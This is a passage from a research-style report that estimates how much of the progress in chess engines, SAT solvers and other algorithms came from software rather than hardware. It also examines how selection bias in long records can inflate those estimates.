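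### The Swedish list from 1984 to 2023

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept a rating list for almost forty years by playing programs against one another at tournament speed. The list's top rating rose from 1,827 at the end of 1985 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 50 points a year. Grace described this progress as fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of ordinary progress.

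The top rating among chess programs rose much less smoothly from year to year than over the long run. Between 1985 and 2007, its yearly change ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 134. The three largest gains, in 1990, 1999 and 2001, all came when the leading program ran on a faster machine than the previous leader had. In 2004 and 2005, on an unchanged machine, the top rating rose by less than 10 points a year. It then rose by 94 in 2006, when a new engine called Rybka took the lead.

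The biggest jump came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. The SSDF had introduced a machine with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and Rybka 3 came out at about the same time. According to Grace, the average program on the list gained 120 points from the new machine. If Rybka gained as much, the other 183 points came from better software. *The New Chess World Champion* credits part of Rybka's improvement to Larry Kaufman, who tested changes in actual games to tune how the engine judged positions.

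Grace found large jumps on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, at around the same time as the jump on the Swedish list, and neither had changed its hardware. This is evidence of a real advance in software, although some people have dismissed the Swedish jump as a quirk of that list. The size of the advance is uncertain because changes in testing methods can also shift ratings. The top ratings on CEGT fell by about 200 points in 2012, probably because the testers changed their method, and a CCRL organiser attributed some of that list's later jumps to similar changes.

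The SSDF's top rating then barely changed, going from 3,238 in 2008 to 3,241 in 2013. It fell slightly in three of those years even though the older programs were still available, so small yearly changes are a poor measure of the best engine's strength. Progress resumed as Komodo and Stockfish took the lead.

The list can give a rough estimate of software progress if the comparison is limited to years when the leading programs ran on the same machine.

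| Machine | Period | Top rating | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 |
| Core 2 Quad, 2.4 GHz | 2008–2016 | 3,238 to 3,366 | 16 |
| Ryzen, 3.6 GHz | 2017–2021 | 3,406 to 3,578 | 43 |

These periods account for 526 of the 869 points gained between 2001 and 2021, or 61%. The other 343 points came in the two years when the machine changed. Crediting software with the extra 183 points in 2008 raises its share to 82%. Draws and diminishing returns affect these shares of rating points in ways they would not affect a share based on computing power.

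### Neural networks and the years to 2026

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, judged positions with NNUE, a small neural network that runs efficiently on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's developers reported that the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours. Doggers put the rating gain at about 130 points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

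The measured gain depends heavily on how long the engines have to think. Computer Chess Index (2026) tested successive versions of Stockfish on one type of processor with one set of openings. Version 12 was 168 points stronger than version 11 when each side had about eight seconds for the game, 105 points stronger with a minute and 90 points stronger with almost two and a half minutes. (Each side also received a little extra time per move.)

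The top rating on the SSDF list, which used much slower games, rose by only 44 points between Stockfish 10 in 2019 and Stockfish 12 in 2020. Computer Chess Index found a 137-point difference between the same two versions even in its longest games.

Chess programs have kept improving, though this might not be clear from the Swedish list alone. That list ended in 2023 with a top rating of 3,586, only 13 points higher than in 2020. In Computer Chess Index's ratings, Stockfish gained 227 points (42 a year) in the shortest games and 135 points (25 a year) in the longest between version 12 and version 18, which was released in January 2026.

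Stockfish continued to improve through 2026. Its developers reported a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in September, over version 18. Pohl (2026), who runs long games from openings that favour White, measured a gain of 30. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish's rating rose by 94 points between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19, or about 30 a year. A development version from late November was another 15 points higher.

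The level of a chess rating means little outside its own list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another. The lists use different starting positions and different pools of opponents. Joining ratings from two lists could therefore create a jump of more than 260 points without any change in the engine.

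### How much strength more computing buys

Chess engines choose moves by searching through possible continuations, so a faster computer can look further ahead. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who worked on the chess machine Belle, ran matches between versions of it that differed only in how many levels of moves they searched. Grace reports that each extra level added about 200 rating points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, each level added less.

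Searching one level deeper took about six times as much computing, or 2.6 doublings, and added 200 rating points. That is about 77 points per doubling.

Ed Schröder (2021), who wrote the engine Rebel, tested much stronger engines by giving one copy of the same engine more time than another. The table shows the rating gained from each doubling of thinking time.

| Thinking time per move | Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Stockfish 14 |
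|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 55 | 37 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 47 | 35 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 44 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | 27 |

Komodo Dragon gained less from each successive doubling. Stockfish's gains also shrank overall, though its last gain was larger than the one before. Fruit 2.1, a 2005 engine rated about 1,000 points lower, gained 112 to 124 points from each of the same four doublings, with no clear decline.

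Draws partly explain why the strongest engines show small rating gains. When Stockfish 14 had two seconds against one, 84% of the games were draws, compared with 39% for Fruit. The published scores imply that the Stockfish with more time won about five games for every one it lost, while the Fruit with more time won fewer than four. Extra time therefore gave Stockfish a bigger advantage in decisive games, although its rating gain was less than a third of Fruit's. Stockfish lost so few games that its ratio is only approximate.

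The rating gain from more computing can also vary greatly for a single engine. Hippke, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500, lowered it by 335. A gain of about 100 points required a 16-fold increase in computing near the top of this range, but an increase of less than 25% at the bottom. A single rule for converting rating gains into compute-equivalent gains, such as the popular 70 points per doubling, can therefore be wrong by a large factor.

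The slope also changes as software improves. Kominek measured the largest gain each version of Stockfish got from doubling the positions it could examine. This gain was 100 points for version 1.3, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. The largest gain for version 16 came at very low position counts, far below what a modern computer can examine. The tests did not measure how well an engine manages its clock, and the work done per position changed about twofold between versions.

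### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Researchers can avoid this conversion by giving the old engine more time until the match is even. Hippke did this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) with Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Both versions used their default settings and swapped colours between games. Hippke varied the thinking time over a wide range and recommended at least 100 games per test.

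Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. To estimate hardware progress, Hippke compared good processors that cost less than $1,000 in each year. The 2021 processor examined 78 million positions a second, about eight times as many as the 10 million examined by the 2013 processor.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when given eight times as much computing. On CCRL's list, it was 379 points behind the newer version it was compared with, so the extra computing closed 50% of the gap. In Stockfish's own tests, where new versions play old ones, the gap was 631 points, and the same gain closed only 30% of it. Hippke concluded that computing explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms the other 50 to 70%.

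In compute equivalents, algorithms supplied five doublings (32×) and hardware three (8×). The algorithmic share is therefore 5/8, or about 62%.

Both rating gaps compare the two versions on roughly equal hardware, so they already measure the gain from software, and faster hardware adds to it. Hippke's percentages are therefore slightly different from shares of total progress. By Schröder's figures, three doublings of thinking time were worth 87 points to Stockfish 14, which would make the total gain about 466 points on CCRL's scale (379 + 87). As with benchmark points, software's share depends on whether software or hardware improves first. It is 81% if software does and 59% if hardware does, because the first 189 points then come from hardware. This is only a rough calculation because it mixes ratings from different kinds of match.

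The rating figures are not fully consistent. The first three doublings gave Stockfish 3 an average of 63 points each, so the last two would have to add 95 each to close a gap of 379. That would mean returns were rising, whereas other experiments show them falling. The 32-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from evenly matched play and doesn't depend on a rating scale.

The hardware figure is less certain because much of the eightfold increase came from extra cores, which help engines less than extra speed does. The 2021 processor had 16 cores and the 2013 one had four. Grace quotes a rule of thumb among chess programmers that doubling the speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. If the newer processor was equivalent to only four times as much thinking time, the algorithmic share would be 71%.

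Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected similar results in longer ones. Both engines were versions of Stockfish and shared many ideas, so the result might not hold for engines with different designs. The experiment can't establish what share of chess progress in general came from algorithms, but it is still the clearest direct measurement of an old engine against a new one.

### When one engine loses every game

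Hippke first tried to compare engines that were much further apart. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer and lost them all. A score of zero converts to an infinite rating difference, so the match cannot place Rebel on the rating scale.

A match in which one engine loses every game can still give a minimum for the rating gap. Rebel's rating on a 1990s computer was 1,129 points below Stockfish 13's, which implies an expected score of 0.15%. If Rebel's only points came from draws, it would draw about one game in 333, and the chance of no draws in 1,000 games would be about 5%. (Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games, but this does not follow from the Elo formula.) The gap was therefore probably at least 1,100 points even on modern hardware, but it could be much larger. An unfinished solver run likewise gives only a minimum for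 the solving time.

More games would eventually produce a few draws, but handicapping the stronger engine is much quicker. In *The future of computer chess* (October 2025), Ronald de Man discussed a match between Fruit 2.1 and an April 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet use a neural network. Both ran on a single core of the same computer. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily, so the compute-equivalent gain over the 15 years between the two engines was more than 1,000-fold.

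Christopher Whittington objected that modern engines depend on large memories as well as speed. De Man replied that computers in 2005 already had enough memory for the Stockfish version in the match. He estimated that a single processor core became less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020. Given that estimate, the algorithmic share is at least 75%.

More recently, Stockfish's developers said that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the published gains.

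| Engines | Period | Compute-equivalent gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 to Stockfish (April 2020) | 15 years | more than 1,000× | less than 18 months |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 8 years | 32× | 19 months |
| Stockfish 14 to 17 | 3 years | at least 6× | at most 15 months |

These figures show no slowdown, although Computer Chess Index found a gain of only 75 rating points between Stockfish 14 and 17 in its longest games. The tests are too few, and their engines and speeds too different, to establish a steady rate. But they show that small rating gains can accompany large savings in computing.

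### Openings that give one side an advantage

Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting each game from a position in which one side is close to winning. The engines play every position twice, swapping colours after the first game. If the stronger engine wins with the better side and holds a draw with the worse one, it wins the pair by 1.5 points to 0.5.

In Pohl's tests from such openings, White won 36.5% of 39,000 games, Black won 0.1% and 63.4% were draws. This draw rate is well below that of top engines from balanced positions, even though each side had 30 minutes for the game.

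These openings also create a new limit on scores, because Black almost never wins. Even a perfect engine could score only about 75%, by winning every game as White and drawing every game as Black. That score corresponds to a rating lead of 191 points, compared with 35 when 90% of games are draws.

Pohl calls ratings from unbalanced openings "Celo", for computer Elo, because they don't correspond to human ratings. They also aren't interchangeable with ratings from balanced openings, so if researchers switched from balanced to unbalanced openings halfway through a long record, progress would seem to speed up at that point.

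Another approach is to ignore draws. Larry Kaufman, in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, writes that this keeps rating gains from shrinking in longer games. He adds that doubling the gains measured from openings near the border between a win and a draw gives a good estimate of the gains with draws ignored. But very strong engines draw almost all their games against each other, so testers would have to play many more games to get enough that count.

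### Old and new engines on old and new computers

Even an exact compute-equivalent gain depends on the strength at which researchers measure it. Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), proposed two matches to find out how much this matters:

1. Run an old engine on a computer of its own time, and find how little computing a new engine needs to match it.
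2. Run a new engine on a modern computer, and find how much computing the old engine needs to match it.

One way to compare two chess engines is to find how much hardware the new engine needs to match the old one. This measures improvement at the level for which programmers designed the old engine. Finding how much hardware the old engine needs to match the new one also includes how well the new engine has adapted to bigger computers. Christiano imagined that the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware.

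The answers differ whenever the two engines gain different amounts from extra computing. Suppose the new engine is 200 points stronger on the old computer, and each doubling of computing adds 50 points to the old engine and 70 to the new one. In the first match, the new engine can give up 2.9 doublings (200/70) before it loses its lead, which is about a sevenfold gain. If modern computers are ten doublings faster, the new engine leads by 400 points in the second match. The old engine then needs eight more doublings (400/50) to catch up, which is a 256-fold gain. When the ten doublings from hardware are included, algorithms account for 22% of all doublings by the first match and 44% by the second.

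It isn't obvious which match would give the larger gain in practice. Kominek's curves are steeper for newer versions, which suggests the second match would. But in Schröder's tests, doubling the time from one second to two added 88 points to Stockfish 11 and only 38 to Stockfish 14. If that difference continued at longer times, the older engine would need less extra computing to catch up than the example assumes.

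In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could play at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. The algorithmic gain was equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing, or about ten years of progress, but it shrank on even slower machines. A year later, Hippke replaced general estimates of processor speed with Stockfish timings on old computers, which moved the date to 1997. Engines running on the hardware of their own time reached that level in about 2006.

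The second match is harder because the old engine has to run on modern computers and use them well. Many engines from before about 1996 couldn't use several cores efficiently. Early versions of Fritz were Hippke's and Christiano's first choice, but they don't work with current testing software. Rebel 6 ran but lost every game. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 is a match of this kind, but it covers only eight years.

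Christiano wanted to match the memory of the old computer and leave out any chess knowledge that only a modern computer could have produced. Hippke estimated that 140 terabytes of solved endgames add about 50 rating points, while opening books and extra memory for the search add little. One commenter pointed out that NNUE, Stockfish's neural network, needs more memory than a typical 1997 computer had, so the best modern engine might not run on one at all. Christiano preferred a Stockfish version from before it used NNUE.

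Removing the neural network would make the comparison fairer to the old computer but also remove one of the largest recent advances in software. Kominek notes that Stockfish's developers use the equivalent of a supercomputer to build an engine that runs on laptops and phones. In a test on equal hardware, the whole gain counts as software progress, even though programmers could not have built the engine on the computers of 1997.

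## Whether long records are studied because progress was steady

People who study algorithmic progress often use chess, LP and MILP, which all have records covering decades. Most computing problems have no such record. If algorithms improved unusually quickly or steadily on the problems that do, these records would give a misleading picture of computing in general. This would be survivorship bias, which arises when only the records that lasted or showed progress are available for study.

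### How a record comes to be studied

People tend to notice a field because it improved fast. In 2010, scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the supporting data came from linear solvers alone. One reader who commented on the 2013 announcement of Grace's survey reported that web browsers had become 134 times faster at running JavaScript in about ten years on the same hardware. Another mentioned a gain of 20 orders of magnitude in three years in verifiable computation, which lets people check work done by someone else's computer.

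A long record also needs people who keep competing. When progress stops, researchers may move on and the record ends, so the records that continue today are mostly from fields where effort still brings progress. But a record can also end while progress continues, as the Swedish chess list did in 2023.

Old programs also have to run on a computer that researchers can still use. Hernandez and Brown could follow MILP solvers for 21 years because companies had sold them in distinct releases. The old programs that people preserve are probably among the best of their time, which makes the start of the record too strong and the measured gain too small.

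Finally, authors pick examples to make a case. Someone seeking funding for software research has good reason to cite the field where software helped most.

### Fast records and smooth records

Choosing fields where algorithms improved quickly raises both the measured rate of algorithmic progress and the share of total progress attributed to algorithms, but choosing fields where they improved steadily need not change either. Suppose that algorithms in two fields become 32 times faster over ten years. In one field their speed doubles every two years, and in the other the whole gain comes from a single discovery. Both fields have the same average rate, and the same algorithmic share if hardware improved equally. Someone who studied only the steady field would get both figures right but would be too confident about how much progress to expect in the next two years.

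A curve can also look smooth because it averages many problems, even if nobody chose the field for its steady progress. Suppose each problem has a 10% chance every year of becoming ten times faster to solve, and otherwise stays the same. The record for one problem is flat with occasional jumps. Across 100 independent problems, the geometric mean speed-up is typically about 26% a year, and in roughly two years out of three it falls between 17% and 35%.

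Hernandez and Brown attribute the steadiness of Bixby's MILP record partly to averaging. They also call that steadiness surprising, which suggests that they didn't choose the record for it. For AI, they looked for difficult tasks with lasting interest, good public information and general agreement that progress had been large. The last criterion favors tasks where progress was fast, but none of the criteria depends on whether it was steady.

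### Grace's warnings about selection

In "On Selection", a short section of the 2013 survey, Grace warns that the problems that come to mind first may be those with unusually fast or slow progress. Grace advises readers to consider what an author wants to show and to treat many of the estimates as optimistic. Competitions are better evidence than retrospective comparisons, and problems singled out early are better evidence than problems chosen after some progress. Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than those people care about, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work.

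Several of Grace's cases have this weakness. People noticed MILP after its large speed-ups. The physics simulations come from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation, and Grace thinks its authors probably chose examples that showed progress. According to that report, algorithms for simulating one class of magnetic materials gained seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while computers gained three. The algorithmic share is therefore 70%, compared with about half for the other simulations.

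Grace also thinks that the mathematician Martin Grötschel very likely chose a production-planning problem because its speed-up was large. Solvers became about twice as fast on it every year from 1988 to 2003. Grötschel's figures compound to a gain of about 44,000-fold, so this is probably the same model on which Bixby measured a 43,500-fold gain. The average gain for linear programming from 1988 to 2004 was 3,300-fold. Using the single example instead of the average would shorten the doubling time from about 16 months to about 12.

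Hernandez and Brown add two cautions about the MILP record. Bixby designed the benchmark and ran the analysis while leading Gurobi, so he had an incentive to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field where measured algorithmic progress was greater over the same period, so treating MILP as typical means generalising from the fastest case they knew.

### SAT competitions as a planned sample

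SAT is a good test of how much selection matters because it has both a planned record and a set of hand-picked examples. A SAT problem lists conditions on variables that can be true or false. A solver must find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. Researchers have held regular competitions since 2002, and the organisers choose the problems before they know how that year's solvers will perform.

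Grace used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Of 1,294 problems from industry or written by hand, 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and met Grace's conditions for comparison. Grace divided each problem's best time in the later competition by its best time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios. Grace also used 25 types of random problem, for which the organisers generate new examples for each competition. The shares in the table are calculated on the assumption that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

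| Problems | Average time ratio after two years | Yearly fall in time | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handmade, 2007–2009 | 0.75 | 13% | 29% |
| Industrial and handmade, 2009–2011 | 0.41 | 36% | 56% |
| Industrial and handmade, both intervals | 0.65 | 19% | 38% |
| Random, 25th percentile of times | 0.78 | 12% | 26% |
| Random, 75th percentile of times | 0.51 | 29% | 49% |

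The 19% is arithmetically correct, since 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.65. But Grace reports that solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in the summary and by about 10% in the conclusion. The 5 to 15% range also appears in the 2013 announcement and in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017).

Grace does not explain the difference. Converting time into speed makes the difference larger, because a task that takes 19% less time runs about 24% faster. The range of 5 to 15% fits most of the results for 2007–2009, so the summary may be based mainly on those years, but this is a guess. The share is 23% if times fall by 10% a year and 38% if they fall by 19%. The tables are the better guide because readers can check Grace's calculations.

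Even 19% a year is probably too low. Grace's average gives too much weight to problems that an early solver happened to finish quickly, and later solvers are unlikely to repeat that luck. Grace also excluded problems that no solver finished in one of the two years, so newly solvable problems don't count. And 138 of the 189 comparisons come from the slower interval. If both intervals counted equally, the estimated fall in times would be about 26% a year.

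The type of average also makes progress in SAT look slower than progress in MILP. Grace found that the ratios of new to old solving time for individual problems were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, though a small fraction of problems took longer than before. If the ratios were spread exactly evenly over that range, their ordinary average would be 0.5, a twofold gain, and their geometric mean would be 0.37, a 2.7-fold gain. Grace used the ordinary average, while studies of MILP solvers usually use the geometric mean.

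Tuning solvers to known problems could raise the estimate. Grace doubted that this effect was large, because solvers improved more on random problems, which are new each time, than on repeated ones. But that was true only at the 75th percentile, and at the 25th they improved less on random problems.

### Examples chosen after the fact

João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected examples to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. Grace reproduces the times.

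| Problem | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 s | 0.11 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 s | 1.2 s | 0.95 s | 0.02 s |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 s | 11.85 s | 0.08 s | 0.01 s |
| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | 2.9 s |
| c6288 | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s |

The time for bf1355-638 fell 16,400-fold in two years. Grace could not tell which computers produced these times, but if hardware speed had doubled, the algorithmic share of the gain would be about 93%, compared with 38% in the planned competitions.

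The gain was real. Solvers in the early 1990s mostly tried values for the variables, worked out the consequences and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In 1996, a solver called Grasp also identified which choices had caused the contradiction and added a condition that ruled out that combination. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, stops a solver from repeating the same mistake in other parts of the search, which on some problems removes almost all the work.

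The two samples also cover different years, and solvers may have improved faster in the 1990s on every kind of problem, so we can't attribute the whole gap to selection. But a single example can be very unrepresentative even within one period. In the competition data, the times for some problems barely changed, while others fell to a tiny fraction of what they had been.

### How chosen problems can imitate a fast start

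Marques-Silva's examples seem to show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Later tests on an overlapping set of nine problems strengthen that impression. PicoSAT, a 2008 solver, was faster than MiniSat, a 2003 solver, on three problems, by at most a factor of 2.5. It was slower on four, and neither solver finished the other two.

Choosing problems with early breakthroughs can produce this pattern even when progress in the field hardly slows. Suppose each unsolved problem has a 5% chance each year of a breakthrough that makes it 1,000 times faster to solve, with no further gain possible afterward.

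| Problems in the sample | Gain in years 1–2 | Gain in years 3–10 |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 2× | 8× |
| Those with a breakthrough in years 1–2 | 1,000× | none |

The full sample improves by about 40% a year at first and 25% a year at the end. In the chosen sample, progress is very fast for two years and then stops. An author who instead waited until year 10 and chose every problem that had improved by then would find fairly steady progress, because the breakthroughs would be spread over the decade, but would overstate the total gain as 1,000-fold instead of 16-fold.

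Some of the slowdown on individual problems is probably real. In the planned competitions, solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. As a problem becomes easier, there is less left to gain. Part of the difference between the two rates is due to chance, because some of the slow times were unlucky runs.

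Reruns on new problems show that SAT solvers kept improving. Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah had argued that the field had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The SAT Museum* by running past competition winners on one type of computer with problems from six competitions. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in every set, including the one from 2002. The following figures come from an update, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), which also used 5,355 problems from an anniversary competition.

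| Solver | Solved, 2022 problems | Solved, anniversary problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff, 2001 | 12% | 32% |
| SatELite, 2005 | 37% | 49% |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 48% | 57% |
| Glucose, 2012 | 50% | 60% |
| MapleSAT, 2019 | 61% | 69% |
| Kissat, 2021 | 71% | 74% |

Progress was uneven on both sets. From 2008 to 2012, the percentage solved rose by less than one point a year, compared with four to six points a year from 2001 to 2005. Averaging over the anniversary set, which has 13 times as many problems, did not remove the slow period, because a new technique tends to help with many problems at once. SAT's record is therefore long and much studied, but not especially steady. Biere and colleagues describe mostly slow yearly gains with jumps every three to five years.

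They also acknowledge their own stake in the result, since all of them had entered or organised the competitions. The choice of problems also affects the result, because teams have to submit problems when they enter and may choose ones that suit their solvers. The 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's 400 problems, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 problems, the 2023 winner solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. Someone who looked only at the 2023 problems would see a large advance that does not appear on the 2022 problems.

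### Old SAT solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared algorithms and hardware by running three solvers from 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a computer from 1999 and a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
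| Solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 92 | 186 |

New solvers on the old computer did almost exactly as well as old solvers on the new one. Better algorithms add 51 solved problems if they come before the new hardware and 95 if they come after it. The average is 73, or 50% of the total gain of 145. If the best of the three solvers is counted for each problem, old solvers on the new computer lead slightly, by 134 to 124.

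This 50% is a share of problems solved, so it isn't directly comparable with a share based on running times. The computers are 20 years apart and the solvers only 13 to 16, so algorithms contributed slightly more per year than hardware did.

The search for old solvers also shaped the comparison. The source code of one strong solver, Siege, seems to be lost, although a runnable copy survives. Fichte and colleagues excluded an early version of Chaff because it gave nine wrong answers, and Grasp because of a bug in how it read problems. They also left out several solvers that predated clause learning and solved fewer than 20 problems even on the new computer.

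As a result, all three solvers in the old group date from after the largest known advance in the field. SATO, a solver from 2000, solved only 19 problems on the 2019 computer, while the modern solver Glucose solved 105 on the 1999 computer. Starting the comparison with SATO would have clearly favored algorithms over hardware. But Fichte and colleagues also rejected the newest competition problems because many were too large for the old computer, and this helped the new solvers, which had to run on it.

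Preserving old code can also make progress look too large. Biere and colleagues had to repair several old solvers, some of which silently cut off conditions that were too long. When they ran Siege on the 2022 problems, it failed on 344, and 102 of those failures were not timeouts. Some of the 102 may have occurred because the software could not handle modern problems at all, regardless of its search method.

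The experiment with swapped computers also shows that newer hardware helped only some algorithms. Fichte and colleagues tested programs by Donald Knuth that represent different periods of SAT solving. The oldest method solved six problems on each computer, while Knuth's clause-learning solver solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. A record that follows only successful methods will overstate how much the others would have gained from faster computers.

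### A broader sample from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid relying on a few famous cases. They examined 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, aiming for one per area in every decade since the 1960s, and listed the problems that the textbook authors considered important. This gave 113 algorithm families, each containing algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

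They measured how the worst-case number of steps grows with input size. If an old algorithm needs n² steps for n items and a new one needs n, the gain is n-fold, so it is much larger for large inputs. The shares below again assume that hardware speed doubles every two years.

| Input size | Median yearly gain | Algorithmic share at the median | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
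| 1,000 | 6% | 14% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 29% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 42% | 43% |

About half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% gained more than 1,000% a year, usually because a problem that had needed exponentially many steps could now be solved in far fewer. Studying only chess and linear solvers could not have revealed this spread. The median share is also lower than the 57% measured for MILP, as expected if people notice fields that improved fast.

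Textbooks can also favor problems that saw progress, because an author may give a problem a chapter after someone finds an elegant fast method for it. Books from the 1960s, however, could not have chosen problems for gains that came later. Some families also stalled because they had already reached the best possible algorithm, so their lack of progress is not evidence of how hard the rest are to improve.

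The measure also misses some practical progress. When one exponential algorithm replaced another, Sherry and Thompson counted no effective improvement, because large inputs still took too long to solve. By this rule, decades of work on SAT solvers would count as no improvement, even though the solvers handle many large industrial problems that are far easier than the worst case.

Individual families also advance in jumps. One standard problem is to find the stretch of a list whose numbers have the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first algorithm, from 1977, needed about n³ steps, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to n. No further reduction was possible, because a program has to read all n numbers. For a million numbers, this was a trillion-fold gain in five years, with no improvement afterwards. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, the gain is 93% a year, although no single year had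 that rate of improvement.

### Better bounds need not mean faster programs

A smaller exponent counts as an improvement in this survey even if it would make no noticeable difference on a real computer. Suppose a new algorithm lowers the number of steps from n² to n^1.999, a reduction by a factor of n^0.001. For a million items, this saves about 1.4% of the steps. Halving the steps would require an input of 2^1000 items, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore any extra work the new algorithm does at each step.

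Sherry and Thompson checked whether extra work usually cancels such gains. In the 65% of families where they could count the steps in the first and last algorithms, the extra work made almost no difference on average. But they note that steps are hardest to count in the most complicated algorithms. Researchers have improved the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication several times with methods that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented.

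### How much selection can change the share

A simple model shows how large the bias could be. Suppose the yearly gain from algorithms, measured as a natural logarithm, is normally distributed across fields with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Hardware adds 0.35 a year in every field, which is a doubling about every two years. The share of progress due to algorithms is then their average gain divided by the sum of that gain and 0.35.

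| Fields studied | Average yearly log gain | Doubling time of algorithms | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 3.5 years | 36% |
| Fastest half | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 51% |
| Fastest quarter | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 56% |
| Fastest tenth | 0.55 | 1.3 years | 61% |

Hardware matters more than algorithms across all fields, but studying only the fastest tenth of fields makes algorithms look more important. It inflates the rate of gain from algorithms to 2.8 times the true average, but their share of progress to only 1.7 times its true value.

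The model is crude. It implies that algorithms get worse in 16% of fields, although people could keep using the old ones. Counting those fields as zero raises the overall share to 38% and doesn't change the figure for the fastest tenth. Sherry and Thompson's data are also far more spread out than a normal distribution, with many families near zero and a few with very large gains. Choosing the fastest families would therefore bias the average even more.

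Selection also affects forecasts. Some fields are fast for lasting reasons, such as steady funding, and others were lucky for a decade. If lasting causes and luck each account for half of the variance in speed, the fastest tenth of fields should gain about 0.38 a year in the next period instead of 0.55. The algorithmic share would then fall from 61% to 52% even if nothing about the fields had changed.

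### When a sample of successes is useful

Selection can also make progress look slower than it was. People who maintain problem collections often drop the easy problems and keep the unsolved ones, as the curators of the MILP library do. Researchers who measure progress only on problems that have stayed unsolved for years will find less than the field has made. Even Marques-Silva's list, which he chose to illustrate fast progress, includes c6288, a problem that none of the listed solvers finished within the time limit. Grace mentions a related worry that organisers of the SAT competitions may reuse a problem because they expect it to stay suitably difficult, which would leave out problems that suddenly became easy.

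A sample of successful fields can also be the right one for some questions. Grace notes that optimistic examples help show how fast progress can be, as long as readers don't mistake them for typical cases. Someone forecasting a heavily funded field may learn more from MILP than from a textbook problem that nobody has worked on since 1975. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown expect rates like those they measured on other AI tasks that attract large investment and on which people agree that progress has been large.

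Investment often follows progress, which weakens this reply. Hernandez and Brown themselves warn that heavily funded problems may be biased towards those where researchers are already advancing. A forecaster who picks fields by their current funding will therefore still pick many that have already progressed well. To avoid this, researchers could list the best-funded fields of, say, 2010 and measure progress in all of them since then, including those that lost their funding when progress stopped.

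## Estimates for language models that do not depend on one benchmark

Benchmarks for language models rarely stay useful for long, so researchers have looked for measures of progress that depend less on the age or score ceiling of a single test. They have used four of these to estimate algorithmic progress: the error in predicting ordinary text, a common scale for dozens of benchmarks, the length of the tasks that models complete, and the price of running the models.

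### Prediction error on fixed texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its prediction error is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that follow. This error can keep falling after a model has reached the maximum score on an exam, although it has a minimum above zero because no model can predict every word.

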